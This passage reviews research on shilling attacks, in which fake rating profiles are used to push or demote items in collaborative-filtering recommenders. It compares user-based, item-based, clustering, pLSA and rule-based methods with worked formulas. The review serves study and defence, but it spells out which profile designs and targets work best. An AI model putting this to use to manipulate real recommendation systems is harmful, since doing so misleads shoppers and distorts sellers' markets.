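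The absence of significance weighting also helps explain why later papers could use short profiles. The user-based algorithm that Mobasher and colleagues described is otherwise close to Lam and Riedl's, but it doesn't reduce the similarity between two users who have few rated items in common. A short profile that works against this algorithm could fail completely on a site that uses significance weighting.

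Operators could also raise the minimum similarity, but the algorithm would then be able to predict fewer ratings. In Herlocker and colleagues' tests with significance weighting, it could predict 96% of the requested ratings at a minimum of 0.1, 72% at 0.2 and 15% at 0.5. They also tried giving less weight to films on which everybody agrees, because two people who both love *Titanic* may have little else in common. By the same reasoning, agreement with a bandwagon profile would count for less. But they tested this weighting with a different similarity measure and found no significant difference in accuracy, so an operator who cared only about accuracy had no reason to adopt it.

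### What a fake profile does to item similarities

In an item-based method, the fake profile doesn't become anyone's neighbour. It adds one term to the numerator of the adjusted cosine between the target $t$ and each other item $j$ that it rates:

$$(r_t-\bar r)(r_j-\bar r)$$

where $\bar r$ is the fake profile's own mean. It also adds the squares of the two differences to the sums in the denominator. The random profile from the ten-book shop gave T a 5, C a 3, D a 5, H a 4 and I a 3, for a mean of 4. It therefore adds −1 for T and C, +1 for T and D, 0 for T and H, and −1 for T and I. The next random profile has other fillers with other ratings, and over many profiles these terms tend to cancel. The squares in the denominator never cancel, so random fillers mostly drag the target's similarities towards zero.

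The terms for the other items don't cancel perfectly. The differences from the mean within any profile add up to zero, so these terms add up to $-(r_t-\bar r)^2$, which is −1 in this profile. The sum is negative for every recipe that rates the target above the profile's mean. An attacker therefore can't use star ratings to make the target more similar to everything at once. A profile that raises the numerators for some items must lower those for the others by more in total. The segment profile is designed to favour the horror titles at the expense of unrelated books.

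Top ratings for the same pair of items do accumulate. Suppose ten real users have rated both the target and a horror title, each rating is one star from that user's mean, and overall the two titles' ratings are unrelated. The similarity is 0. Five fake profiles that rate both titles 1.6 above their own mean change it to

$$\frac{5\times2.56}{10+5\times2.56}\approx0.56$$

With 200 such real users instead of ten, the same five profiles produce a similarity of only 0.06.

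The sums in Sarwar and colleagues' formula include only people who have rated both items. A bestseller may have thousands of ratings, but only those from people who have also rated the target book can dilute the attack, and there are few such people if the target is new. If no real user has rated both books, a single fake profile gives them a similarity of 1. Significance weighting would cut that to 0.02, and Lam and Riedl noted that practical item-based systems do scale similarities by the number of ratings in common.

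Other versions include all of each item's raters in the denominator, so a bestseller's popularity always works against the attacker. Suppose a target has five real ratings, none from people who have rated the other title, and ten fake profiles like those above. If every real rating is again one star from its user's mean, the target's similarity is 0.19 to a bestseller with 600 ratings and 0.43 to a niche title with 90. With only common raters included, both would be 1. An attacker who doesn't know which version a site runs is safer with niche favourites than with bestsellers.

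The same choice affects user-based methods. In *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, Van Roy and Yan (2009) tested an algorithm whose similarity formula counted only the items two users shared in the numerator, but everything each had rated in the denominator. This formula penalises very long fake profiles. A profile that rates 3,404 films, compared with a user who has rated 134, keeps about a fifth of its similarity, because most of its ratings enlarge only the denominator.

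Changing the target's similarities to other items can raise its predicted rating for some users and lower it for others. Suppose its similarities to films A, B, C and D are 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4. The item-based prediction is 2.1 for Alice and 3.9 for Bob. An attack that changes the similarities to 0.6, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 raises Alice's prediction to 3.75 and lowers Bob's to 2.25. Lam and Riedl saw the same effect in small examples of their own, where pushing an item for some users demoted it for others. This doesn't matter to an attacker who is targeting only users like Alice, but one who wants to raise the item's average prediction across the site may gain very little.

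### Accuracy, stability and a vote among neighbours

These examples depend on the numbers chosen. O'Mahony, Hurley and colleagues (2004), in *Collaborative Recommendation*, looked for more general results and divided robustness into accuracy and stability. Accuracy is whether recommendations are still right when the data contain false ratings, deliberate or not. Stability is whether an attack leaves the recommendations unchanged. An algorithm that predicts three stars for everything is perfectly stable but mostly inaccurate. They measured stability as the share of predictions for the attacked items that changed by no more than a chosen amount.

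According to Van Roy and Yan's summary, O'Mahony and colleagues analysed an algorithm that predicts the majority rating among a user's neighbours. In their model, there are very many users, each has rated every product, and the fake users rate exactly as honest users would, except on one product. Under these assumptions, O'Mahony and colleagues bounded the prediction error for that product as a function of the percentage of ratings that come from manipulators.

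A simple version of the vote shows why the percentage matters so much. Fake users who match honest ones on everything else will make up about the same share of a large neighbourhood as they do of the whole database. If a share $p$ of the honest neighbours like the target and every fake neighbour votes for it, the majority changes once the fake share exceeds

$$\frac{1-2p}{2(1-p)}$$

If 30% of honest neighbours like the target, fake profiles must make up 29% of the neighbourhood to flip the prediction. If only 10% like it, they must make up 44%. The prediction stays the same until the fake profiles pass this threshold, then flips for everyone in the group.

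Those are huge attacks, but the assumption that everyone has rated everything makes the algorithm look more robust than it is. On a real site, only users who have rated the target can vote on it, and every fake user has rated it. Suppose an attacker adds 94 profiles to a site with 943 real users, 100 of whom have rated the target. The fake profiles are 9% of the accounts but 48% of the possible voters.

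### Van Roy and Yan's bound

Van Roy and Yan dropped the assumption of complete ratings and allowed manipulators to use any strategy, including one based on full knowledge of the honest data and the algorithm. They considered algorithms that output probabilities, such as a 60% chance that a user will like a product. More exactly, such an algorithm learns a probability distribution $P$ over complete sets of ratings and updates it as a user rates things. They call it linear if learning from two data sets together gives the weighted average of what it would learn from each:

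$$P(\cdot\mid Y,Z)=(1-f)\,P(\cdot\mid Y)+f\,P(\cdot\mid Z)$$

Here $Y$ is the honest data, $Z$ is the fake data, and $f$ is the share of all accounts that are fake. Their theorem is that, for any linear algorithm,

$$\text{distortion}\le\frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{1}{1-f}$$

where $n$ is the number of products that the user has rated. Distortion is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, between the predictions with and without the fake data, averaged over those $n$ products.

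This is because the mixture gives every possible set of ratings at least $1-f$ times the probability that the honest data alone would give it, however the attacker designs $Z$. The total divergence over a user's history therefore can't exceed $\ln\frac{1}{1-f}$, and the average over $n$ products can't exceed $\frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{1}{1-f}$. Intuitively, each rating from a real user is evidence about which data set describes that person better, and fake data that lead to wrong predictions lose influence.

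A corollary puts the result in terms of ratings. With ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the root-mean-square change in the predictions is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{1}{1-f}}$$

If 10% of accounts are fake and the user has rated 22 products, this comes to just under 0.05, or a fifth of a star on a five-star scale. Van Roy and Yan conclude from this that a system can limit the damage from an attack of that size by asking new users to rate 21 products before it recommends anything. If its like-or-dislike predictions are right 80% of the time without manipulation, they can then stay right at least 75% of the time under attack.

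Nearest-neighbour methods have no such guarantee, as Van Roy and Yan proved with a counterexample. All honest users like the odd-numbered products and dislike the even-numbered ones. The products come in pairs, and each honest user has rated some pairs and left the others blank. Every combination of rated and blank pairs occurs once. The attacker copies every honest profile and fills the blank pairs with the opposite opinions, so half of all profiles are fake. A new user with the same tastes as the honest users rates the products in order. To predict each rating, the algorithm takes the profiles that include that product and uses the ones that best match the user's earlier ratings.

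When the next product is odd-numbered, the best matches form three groups of equal size: honest users who like it, fake copies of those users, who also like it, and fake copies of honest users who left it blank, which dislike it. The honest users copied in the last group have no ratings for the product to offset the fake ones, so the prediction is 2/3 when it should be 1. Predictions for even-numbered products are right, so the root-mean-square error stays at $1/(3\sqrt2)\approx0.24$ after every completed pair. For a linear algorithm with half its data fake, the bound is below this after seven ratings and is 0.09 after 40.

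This attack needs a copy of every honest profile and as many fake accounts as real ones. The example proves that nearest-neighbour methods can fail to recover as a user's history grows, but not that random or bandwagon profiles cause this failure. Van Roy and Yan acknowledged that someone might design a neighbour method that handles their example.

Van Roy and Yan showed that every linear algorithm is a form of kernel density estimation, so, much like a neighbour method, it weights each stored profile in the prediction by how well the profile fits the user. In the version they tested, each star of disagreement on an item divides a profile's weight by about five, and the effects multiply across items. The average profile differs from Alice's by four stars in total, so it gets about a thousandth of the weight of a profile identical to hers. A profile with no ratings of A to D would get five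 times as much weight as the average one. By contrast, the average profile's Pearson correlation with Alice's was 0.95. In Van Roy and Yan's test on Netflix ratings, the kernel method stayed within the bound, while the nearest-neighbour method went well beyond it.

The bound has limits that matter for shilling. It concerns a hypothetical user whose ratings follow the distribution the algorithm learned from honest data, so it guarantees less for someone like Bob if the algorithm models him badly. It applies to linear algorithms, and in a weaker form to some others that become nearly linear as their data grow, but not to latent-factor models in general. It also limits only average distortion, whereas a push attack usually targets a single product, and Van Roy and Yan said they offer no guarantee for individual products. The total distortion is still limited, but an attack may concentrate all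 of it on one item, and then a longer history doesn't help. For an attack as large as Lam and Riedl's largest, 100 fake users among 7,463 real ones, the formula allows a shift of about a third of a star on a single product. Lam and Riedl measured a shift of more than a star when they used that many average profiles against user-based neighbours.

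## Experiments on nearest-neighbour recommenders

O'Mahony's group had already shown that fake profiles could change the predictions of user-based neighbour methods. Lam and Riedl ran the same attacks against a user-based and an item-based method, both tuned as a working site would tune them, and measured changes in recommendation lists as well as in predictions. The item-based method was much harder to manipulate. A year later, Mobasher and colleagues found that the segment attack also works against item-based methods if the attacker wants to reach only one group of users.

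### Twenty-four attacks on MovieLens

Lam and Riedl varied the algorithm (user-based or item-based), the profile (random or average), the aim (push or nuke) and the number of fake users (25, 50 or 100). This gave 24 experiments, all on their MovieLens dataset of 7,463 users and 3,404 films. Each fake user rated every film.

Every fake profile attacked the same 22 films. Lam and Riedl chose a mixture of future releases, new releases, obscure films, controversial films and old favourites. One target had no ratings and another had 2,654. Average ratings ranged from 1.72 to 4.49.

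These are the results of the push attacks with 100 fake users. The "after" column follows from the published starting values and percentage increases.

| Algorithm | Profile | Prediction shift (stars) | Targets in an average top-40 list, before | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-based | Random | 0.83 | 0.57 | 10.0 | 1,649% |
| User-based | Average | 1.30 | 0.57 | 11.5 | 1,918% |
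| Item-based | Random | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.8 | 229% |
| Item-based | Average | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.5 | 117% |

A random list of 40 films would contain about 0.26 targets on average, which is about as many as the item-based lists contained before the attack. After the average attack on the user-based method, the 22 targets took up more than a quarter of each list. The average hit ratio for a single target, which is the number of targets per list divided by 22, rose from 2.6% to 52%. The most successful push attack on the item-based lists, which used 100 random profiles, raised this ratio from 1.1% to 3.6%.

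Most of the effect on the user-based method came from the first few accounts. Twenty-five average profiles, one for every 300 real users, shifted predictions by 1.03 stars and put an average of about eight targets on each list. Quadrupling the number of profiles added only 0.27 stars and between three and four targets. Random profiles, whose ratings have nothing to do with anyone's tastes, had a weaker but still large effect. With 100 profiles, 18% of the predictions for target films reached the maximum of five stars in the random attack, compared with 48% in the average attack. Hardly any reached it on the item-based method, and Lam and Riedl had noticed before that this method seldom predicts very high or very low ratings.

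The item-based method had less of an advantage against nuke attacks. With 100 average profiles, the number of targets in the top 40 fell by 75% on the user-based method and by 71% on the item-based one. The methods differed more in how far predicted ratings shifted, which was 0.96 stars for the user-based method and 0.36 for the item-based one. The percentages describe small changes because few targets had been on anyone's list before the attack. On the item-based method, the number fell from 0.24 targets per list to about 0.07. Still, the push attacks are the main evidence for Lam and Riedl's advice to prefer item-based methods.

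### Two odd results on item-based lists

Average profiles shifted item-based predictions nearly seven times as far as random profiles did, but random profiles were better at getting targets onto top-40 lists when the attack was large. With 25 fake users, top-40 occupancy increased by 150% for random profiles and 158% for average ones. With 100 fake users, the increases were 229% and 117%.

Unexpectedly, random nuke profiles, which gave every target one star, made the item-based method recommend the targets more. With 100 of these profiles, predictions rose by 0.09 stars and top-40 occupancy by 333%, more than in any push attack on that method. Lam and Riedl were unsure why, but suggested that the attack might have had the reverse effect on some users, as they had seen in small examples.

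Attacking 22 films together may explain both results. A fake profile with an average rating of 3.6 that gives two targets five stars adds $1.4\times1.4=1.96$ to the numerator of their similarity. A profile with the same average that gives both one star adds $(-2.6)\times(-2.6)=6.76$. Both kinds of profile make the targets more similar to one another, but the nuke profiles have the larger effect. Some targets were popular and well liked, such as one with 1,828 ratings and an average of 4.49. Someone who gave that film five stars would then get higher predictions for the other targets, because the item-based method would treat those targets as similar to a film that person rated highly.

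Random profiles do little to counter this effect, since the fillers' contributions mostly cancel out. Average push profiles also make the targets similar to hundreds of generally well-liked films. This would raise many users' predicted ratings for the targets to roughly what they give a good film, which is a large average shift but may not be enough to put the targets in the top 40. Average nuke profiles make the targets similar to films that people dislike, so they lower the predictions as intended.

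Attacking one film at a time would test this explanation, but Lam and Riedl reported no such experiment. If the explanation is right, the largest increases on the item-based lists came from attacking 22 films together, and an author promoting one book would gain less from random profiles.

The random nuke attack also exposed a flaw in an older measure, the percentage of target predictions that an attack fails to push to the end of the scale. The random and average nuke attacks on the item-based method both scored about 95% on this measure, although one raised the targets' predicted ratings and the other lowered them.

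### Easy targets and hard-to-see damage

On user-based lists, the films with the fewest ratings were the easiest to push. A target's number of ratings accounted for 87% of the variation in how much 100 average profiles increased its presence in the top 40. Lam and Riedl found no such relationship on the item-based lists. The spread of a film's ratings made no difference with either method, although they had expected films that divide opinion to be easier to manipulate. A film's average rating was related to its prediction shift but not to its gain in the lists. These results come from 22 films, so only the strong relationships mean much.

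The finding about little-rated films matters because new products have few ratings and are the ones sellers most want to promote. One long-standing MovieLens user was convinced that people were shilling new films there, though the site's staff found no evidence. Lam and Riedl suggested that operators get a new item's first ratings from professional critics or trusted volunteers.

A colleague who read a draft suggested that the user-based method was vulnerable only because it used 20 neighbours, so a few fake users could displace the good ones. Lam and Riedl repeated some of the experiments with 500 neighbours. The results hardly changed, and overall the larger neighbourhood was slightly easier to attack. The reason may be that many of the target films had few real ratings. Only users who have rated a film can be neighbours for it, and 11 of the 22 targets had fewer than 100 real ratings,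 so the 100 fake users outnumbered the real candidates for those films. Raising the limit above 20 neighbours allows more of the fake users to be included without increasing the number of real users who have rated the film.

The attacks barely changed the system's overall accuracy, so an operator who watched only that measure would have seen little sign of them. Lam and Riedl measured the mean absolute error, the average gap between predicted and actual ratings, by hiding a fifth of the ratings at a time and predicting them. No attack raised it by more than 0.023 stars. The 22 targeted items had about 10,000 ratings between them, or 1% of the data. Even if every prediction for them had been off by an extra 1.3 stars, the average error would have risen by only 0.013 stars.

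Lam and Riedl judged the evidence insufficient to decide whether accuracy measures are useful for detecting attacks. Researchers sometimes treat differences of about 0.02 in these measures as a significant improvement of one algorithm over another, so a careful operator might notice a sudden jump of that size.

These attackers would have been much easier to catch by counting their ratings. Real users in the data had rated 134 films on average, while the fake users had rated all 3,404. Lam and Riedl acknowledged that an operator could spot such accounts this way, and said they had not tried to limit the effort the attacks required or to hide them. Their user-based results therefore measure the damage from 100 fake accounts when nobody checks them. A cap on the number of ratings per account would force the attacker to use shorter profiles, which significance weighting makes much less effective.

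### Less knowledge, and a narrower audience

Mobasher and colleagues used a smaller data set, MovieLens-100K, with 943 users and 1,682 films. They chose 50 target films with a typical range of ratings, measured the effect on a sample of 50 users and averaged the results. Both of their algorithms used 20 neighbours, and the user-based one had no significance weighting.

Bandwagon profiles performed roughly as well as average profiles against the item-based method, as they had against the user-based one. Average profiles produced a slightly higher prediction shift and hit ratio, but neither attack had much effect. Hit ratios stayed below about 3% even for lists of 50 films, and a list of 50 drawn at random from 1,682 films would include any given film 3% of the time.

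Up to this point the results agreed with Lam and Riedl's. But all these attacks were meant to push a film to everybody, and Lam and Riedl had suspected that attacks on a chosen group would be more effective, easier to devise and harder to detect. Mobasher and colleagues tested whether such attacks were more effective, using a segment attack on fans of five well-known horror films.

For every combination of three of these films that at least 50 users had rated 4 or 5, they picked 50 of those users at random as the targeted group and used the three films as the selected items in the fake profiles. The attack had a modest effect across all users. Within the targeted group, it gave the pushed film a much higher hit ratio than the average attack did, even though fake profiles made up only 1% of all profiles. It also shifted the predictions for these users further than the average attack, which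 requires far more knowledge. A second group, built around Harrison Ford's films, gave similar results, so the effect was not limited to horror fans.

Williams and colleagues, from the same research group, later measured the effect. When they added about ten segment profiles, an attack size of 1%, the item-based method's predictions for the horror fans rose by about 0.6 stars, enough to take a film from the data set's average of 3.6 to 4.2. Unlike Lam and Riedl, they attacked each of their 50 films separately, so the rise can't be due to targets raising one another's predictions.

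The figure is close to a best case for the attacker, though. Every attack's strength varied with the number of fillers, and for each combination of attack and algorithm, Williams and colleagues reported the result at the most damaging filler size, which a real attacker would have to guess. They also gave only prediction shifts in that paper, saying that hit ratios had confirmed the results.

The same segment profiles moved the horror fans' predictions even further on the user-based method. So the item-based method was still more robust than the user-based one, even under an attack designed against it, but it was no longer safe. *Toward trustworthy recommender systems* (2007), a journal article based on more extensive simulations, concluded that both kinds of method are highly vulnerable to specific attacks.

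### How narrow the audience has to be

An attacker can't choose exactly who sees a recommendation, so it matters whether the segment attack works only on devoted fans. Mobasher and colleagues tested this by varying the audience's "focus", the minimum number of the five horror films that each user had rated 4 or 5. They compared groups with a focus of 3, 2 and 1. The groups with lower focus were larger and less devoted to horror. The fake profiles used the same combinations of three films for every group, so only the audience changed. They calculated hit ratios for lists of 17 films, or 1% of the catalogue.

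The attack had the most effect on the focus 3 group and less on each wider one, but its effect on the focus 2 group was still strong. This pattern follows from the item-based formula, which averages the user's own ratings of similar items. Suppose the attack gives each selected horror film a similarity of 0.6 to the target. A user's other neighbouring films, which the user rates 3.4 on average, have a similarity of 0.1, and the method uses 20 films in all. Without any of the horror films, the prediction is 3.4. For a user who gave five stars to three of them, it is

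$$\frac{3(0.6)(5)+17(0.1)(3.4)}{3(0.6)+17(0.1)}\approx4.22$$

It is 4.04 with two of the films and 3.78 with one. The first film contributes nearly half of the total gain, so casual fans are also affected, but less.

This makes the segment attack easier to use than its name suggests, because the intended customers don't have to like every title on the list. But the experiment used an easy genre, since all five horror films are famous. An attacker would have more trouble choosing titles for a niche whose favourites only insiders know, or whose members have rated few of the same things.

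### Later comparisons of the two methods

*Advancing Recommender Systems by mitigating Shilling attacks* repeated the comparison on MovieLens-100K, with attack sizes from 5% to 25% and random, average and bandwagon profiles. It also found that the attacks changed user-based predictions more than item-based ones, and concluded that a site with an item-based recommender may not need to look for fake profiles very often. This conclusion doesn't follow, because the experiment left out the segment attack, which researchers had designed for item-based recommenders.

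Deldjoo, Di Noia and Merra (2019) ran a stronger test of item-based methods in *Assessing the Impact of a User-Item Collaborative Attack on Class of Users*. Each attack tried to push one low-ranked item into one user's top 10, and they counted how often it succeeded. They used a MovieLens data set of a million ratings and a much sparser sample from the review site Yelp, with about 25,000 ratings by 5,135 users on 5,163 businesses. Each fake profile had about as many ratings as the average real one, roughly 166 on MovieLens and five on Yelp. The user-based method is therefore vulnerable even to fake profiles that don't rate every item.

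The experiments tested two attacks that require knowledge about the victim. In the first, a version of the bandwagon attack, the attacker knows which users resemble the victim and gives top ratings to the items most popular among them. In the second, the attacker knows some of the victim's preferences, opens an account with the same preferences and gives top ratings to whatever the site recommends to that account. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded, averaged over attacks with 2, 10, 20 and 50 fake profiles. Active users are those with more ratings than the median user.

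| Data | Source of the selected items | Less active users: user-based | Item-based | Active users: user-based | Item-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | Similar users | 62% | 30% | 46% | 13% |
| MovieLens | Site's recommendations | 30% | 16% | 9% | 11% |
| Yelp | Similar users | 85% | 63% | 88% | 74% |
| Yelp | Site's recommendations | 75% | 7% | 80% | 35% |

The item-based method did better in seven of these eight comparisons, and in all eight corresponding comparisons with 200 or 500 fake profiles. However, attacks on it still often succeeded. When the attacker used similar users' favourites and added 200 or 500 profiles, attacks on the item-based method succeeded 80% to 90% of the time, and those on the user-based method always succeeded.

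However, adding profiles did not always help attacks on item-based recommenders. Against less active MovieLens users, attacks that relied on the site's recommendations succeeded 16% of the time with up to 50 profiles and 9% with 200 or 500. Lam and Riedl's average profiles also put fewer target items on item-based recommendation lists as the number of profiles grew.

An attacker rarely knows as much about a victim as these attacks assume, so the percentages are of little use for judging what an ordinary seller could do. They do suggest that an item-based method's robustness depends on the attacker not knowing what the intended audience likes. Random, average and bandwagon profiles use no such knowledge, the segment attack uses a guess about a group, and Deldjoo and colleagues' attacks use information about one person.

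### From film data sets to larger sites

All the early experiments used MovieLens data, which is unusually dense. Users had filled about 4% of the cells in Lam and Riedl's rating matrix and about 6% in MovieLens-100K, compared with about 0.1% in the Yelp sample. Deldjoo, Di Noia and colleagues (2020) studied how much such differences matter in *How Dataset Characteristics Affect the Robustness of Collaborative Recommendation Models*. They drew many smaller samples from film, business and music data, attacked recommenders trained on each, and used regression to relate the change in hit ratio to the properties of the data. They ran 97,200 simulations, covering six types of attack on user-based and item-based nearest-neighbour recommenders and a factor model.

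Within each combination of data set, attack and algorithm, six properties of the data explained at least 65% of the variation in the attacks' success. Attacks were less successful when the rating matrix was denser or larger. They were more successful when there were more users relative to items, possibly because the target item had fewer items to outrank. How unevenly the ratings were distributed across users and items mattered less consistently, and the spread of the rating values mostly didn't matter.

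A large online shop has a much sparser rating matrix than MovieLens, which by these results should make attacks easier, but the matrix is also much bigger, which should make them harder. The regression can't show which effect is larger on a site with millions of users, because it used far smaller samples. Figures such as Lam and Riedl's 1.30 stars therefore can't be applied to such a shop. The ranking of the two methods is better supported, since it also held on the Yelp data.

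The experiments also did not simulate changes over time. The researchers computed predictions, added all the fake profiles, then recomputed the predictions and compared the two sets. No operator removed accounts in between, and no real user reacted to the new recommendations. On a working site, people who tried a pushed film would rate it themselves. If they disliked it, their ratings would count against the fake ones, and a film that was an easy target on user-based lists because it had few ratings would now have more.

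Lam and Riedl described an earlier experiment by Cosley and colleagues in which users shifted their ratings towards predictions that the researchers had manipulated. An attack that distorts predictions might therefore also distort some genuine customers' ratings, which would remain in the data even if the operator later deleted every fake account.

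## Experiments on recommenders built from clusters, factors and rules

Nearest-neighbour methods work directly from the stored ratings, so a fake profile can influence predictions as soon as it is in the matrix. Model-based methods first condense the ratings into a summary and then recommend from that. Sites originally adopted them for speed, since comparing a visitor with 30 groups of customers is much faster than comparing them with a million individuals. *Model-Based Collaborative Filtering as a Defense Against Profile Injection Attacks* (Mobasher, Burke and Sandvig, 2006) tested whether the summary also protects against fake profiles, using two methods that group similar users. *Robustness of collaborative recommendation based on association rule mining* (2007) added a method based on rules. *A Survey of Collaborative Recommendation and the Robustness of Model-Based Algorithms* (Sandvig,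 Mobasher and Burke, 2008) then compared all of these, plus a method based on factors.

### Four kinds of summary

K-means divides users into a fixed number of groups. It starts with initial centres, assigns each user to the most similar centre, replaces each centre with the average profile of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The recommender then uses these average profiles as neighbours in place of individual users. A fake user is only one member of a group, which should dilute its influence.

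The dilution can be slight, though. Suppose a group has 30 real members and five fake ones. Three of the real members gave the target film two stars, and all five fake members gave it five stars. The other 27 real members have not rated the film, so they do not offset the fake ratings, and the group's average for it is $(3\times2+5\times5)/8$, or about 3.9.

Probabilistic latent semantic analysis (pLSA) allows a user to belong to several groups to different degrees. It assumes that hidden segments $z_1,\dots,z_l$ explain which users go with which items:

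$$P(u,i)=\sum_{k=1}^{l}P(z_k)\,P(u\mid z_k)\,P(i\mid z_k)$$

Training adjusts the probabilities to maximise $\sum_{u,i} r_{u,i}\log P(u,i)$, so a five-star rating counts five times as much as a one-star rating. In Williams and colleagues' version, a user joins every segment for which $P(u\mid z_k)$ exceeds a threshold, or the single best segment if none does. The recommender then compares each visitor with the segments' aggregate profiles. This version used 30 segments because adding more improved accuracy only slightly and made training much slower.

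Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the few directions along which users' ratings differ most. One direction might separate people who prefer action films from people who prefer costume dramas. Each direction is a list of weights, one per film, and a user's position along it is the weighted sum of that user's ratings, after subtracting averages. The recommender calculates similarity between users from a handful of these positions instead of hundreds of ratings. Random filler ratings differ from one fake profile to the next, so they add little to the variation that the main directions capture. However, fake users still have positions along the directions that real tastes produce, and can still become neighbours.

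Association rules take the form "people who like X and Y also like Z". The rule-based method first converts each rating to "like" if it is above the user's own average and to "dislike" otherwise. It then uses the Apriori algorithm to find frequent itemsets, which are combinations of likes and dislikes that occur together in many profiles. Apriori starts with single items and builds larger combinations only from smaller ones that are already frequent. Two numbers describe a rule that leads from a combination $X$ to an item $i$:

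$$\text{support}=\frac{\text{profiles containing both }X\text{ and }i}{\text{all profiles}},\qquad \text{confidence}=\frac{\text{profiles containing both }X\text{ and }i}{\text{profiles containing }X}$$

The system discards combinations whose support is below a minimum. For each user, it finds rules whose left-hand side matches the user's profile and recommends the items on the right-hand side, starting with the rule with the highest confidence.

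### An average attack on five recommenders

Sandvig, Mobasher and Burke attacked 50 films in MovieLens-100K and checked the top-10 lists of 50 test users. Their largest average attack had an attack size of 15% and a filler size of 5%. On this data set, that means about 141 fake profiles with 84 filler ratings each, or nearly 12,000 fake ratings added to 100,000 real ones.

| Recommender | What it compares with the user | Users whose top 10 contained the target |
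|---|---|---|
| User-based nearest neighbours | Individual profiles | Nearly 80% |
| K-means | Average profiles of groups | Nearly 80% |
| PCA | Positions along a few directions | Under 20% |
| pLSA | Aggregate profiles of overlapping segments | A little over 5% |
| Association rules | Frequent combinations of likes and dislikes | A little over 5% |

K-means did no better than nearest neighbours, so summarising the data is evidently not enough. The 2006 paper by Mobasher, Burke and Sandvig was more favourable, reporting significant improvements in robustness for both k-means and pLSA. The difference may arise because an attack of 15% is a severe test, and because a top-10 list can change completely even when a method has halved the shift in predicted ratings. The example of the group with 30 real members suggests another reason. With one fake user for every seven real ones, most groups could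 contain several fakes, and few of the real members will have rated an obscure target.

The gap between 80% and 5% is too large to come from the choice of films or users. But with only 50 test users, the similar results for pLSA and the rules don't establish that the two are equally robust. The 5% figure could still reflect an effect of the attack, because a list of ten films drawn at random from 1,682 would include a given film only 0.6% of the time.

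### Why average profiles fail against rules

Sandvig, Mobasher and Burke attributed the rules' robustness to the filler ratings. The average attack rates each filler film near its mean, so the result is nearly random when the system converts the rating to "like" or "dislike". For example, one fake profile might contain a like for *Jaws* and a dislike for *Psycho*, another the reverse, and a third neither film. All the profiles contain a like for the target, but they have no other consistent ratings that a rule could connect to it, so each profile adds almost nothing to the effect of the others.

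The numbers show how little the profiles have in common. At a filler size of 5%, if the attacker draws new fillers for every profile, about seven of the 141 fake profiles rate *Jaws*, and three or four of them like it. Only these support the rule "people who like *Jaws* also like the target". For a rule that starts from both *Jaws* and *Psycho*, the expected number of supporting profiles is

$$141\times0.05^2\times0.5^2\approx0.09$$

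If the minimum support were 5% of all profiles, a rule would need 55 profiles to support it. The average attack cannot create even the simpler rule unless dozens of real users already like both films.

Treating each rating as a coin toss is an approximation. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 1.1, a film whose mean is one star above the fake profile's own average becomes a "like" about 82% of the time. This makes little difference, because even if every fake profile that rated *Jaws* liked it, only seven fake profiles would support the rule. The random choice of fillers makes the profiles differ more than the random ratings do. If all 141 profiles used the same 84 fillers, about 70 of them would like *Jaws* by coin toss alone, enough to pass the 5% minimum.

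Fake profiles don't need to share exact combinations with one another to work against a nearest-neighbour recommender. The average attack creates many small agreements between a fake user and a real user, and a Pearson correlation adds these up. It doesn't matter whether the next fake profile agrees with that user about the same films or different ones. A rule, however, depends on an exact combination recurring across many profiles, which the average attack's random fillers prevent. The same attack, with the same knowledge of every film's mean rating, therefore reached most users of the nearest-neighbour recommender but few users of the rule-based one.

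### The segment attack repeats the same combination

Segment profiles give the highest rating to the target item and to a few favourites of one group of users, so they repeat the same ratings in a way that average profiles do not. Against a nearest-neighbour recommender, a 1% segment attack, or about nine profiles, put the target in the top 10 for nearly 80% of the targeted group. The average attack used about 141 profiles to reach the same share of users, though it was directed at all users rather than one group.

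Small segment attacks affect rule-based recommenders differently. Suppose the attacker uses three horror films. Each is liked by 200 real users, and 60 real users like all three. No real user likes the target. Every fake profile rates the three films and the target at five and its fillers at one, so the conversion produces four likes and a long list of dislikes. Each profile then supports all seven rules that lead from one, two or three of the horror films to the target.

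| Attack | Fake profiles supporting each rule | Support | Confidence, starting from one horror film | Confidence, starting from all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segment, 1% | 9 | 0.9% | 4% | 13% |
| Segment, 15% | 141 | 13% | 41% | 70% |

With a minimum support of 5%, the smaller attack creates no rules and the larger one creates all seven. If the minimum support is $s$, fake profiles alone can push a combination past it once the attack size reaches $s/(1-s)$, which is 5.3% here. Beyond that point, more profiles raise the rules' confidence, and the target item ranks above genuine recommendations. Sandvig, Mobasher and Burke found that the rule-based recommendations failed completely under a 15% segment attack, although the method had resisted an average attack with the same number of profiles, 141, well. Segment profiles also take less knowledge to build than average profiles.

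Bandwagon profiles should also reinforce one another, since each gives the highest rating to the same bestsellers. The resulting rules would have lower confidence, because more real users like the bestsellers without liking the target. If 200 real users like all three of the chosen bestsellers, 141 bandwagon profiles would produce a rule with 41% confidence, compared with 70% for the horror films.

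pLSA coped better with segment profiles. Williams and colleagues measured prediction shifts among horror fans for attack sizes up to 15%. pLSA was more robust than the item-based method, especially against small attacks. Beyond an attack size of 5%, the shift under pLSA levelled off, while the item-based shift kept growing, though ever more slowly.

The training formula for pLSA suggests one possible reason. It treats a one-star rating as a weak sign that the user and the film belong together, not as a sign of dislike. In a segment profile with three selected films, the target and 84 fillers, the four top ratings have a combined weight of 20 and the fillers a combined weight of 84. Random fillers would then strongly influence which segments the fake user joins, and might place some fake users in different segments from the horror fans. Williams and colleagues did not test this.

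### What the rules cost and what the attackers didn't try

The rule-based method could recommend only about 47% of the items. On MovieLens-100K, this means it would never recommend roughly 890 of the 1,682 films to anyone. The main reason is minimum support, since a film that few people like can't be part of a frequent combination. Lowering the minimum would let the method recommend more films, but an attacker would also need fewer fake profiles.

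Some of the method's robustness therefore comes from its inability to recommend obscure films, whether the interest in them is fake or genuine. This would suit a shop that sells mostly bestsellers, but not one that wants to help customers find new or unusual things. *Robustness of collaborative recommendation based on association rule mining* reported that the rules could match nearest neighbours in accuracy, but accuracy doesn't account for the films a system leaves out. pLSA had a better balance in these tests, because it strongly resisted the average attack, was about as accurate as nearest neighbours, and didn't depend on a minimum support.

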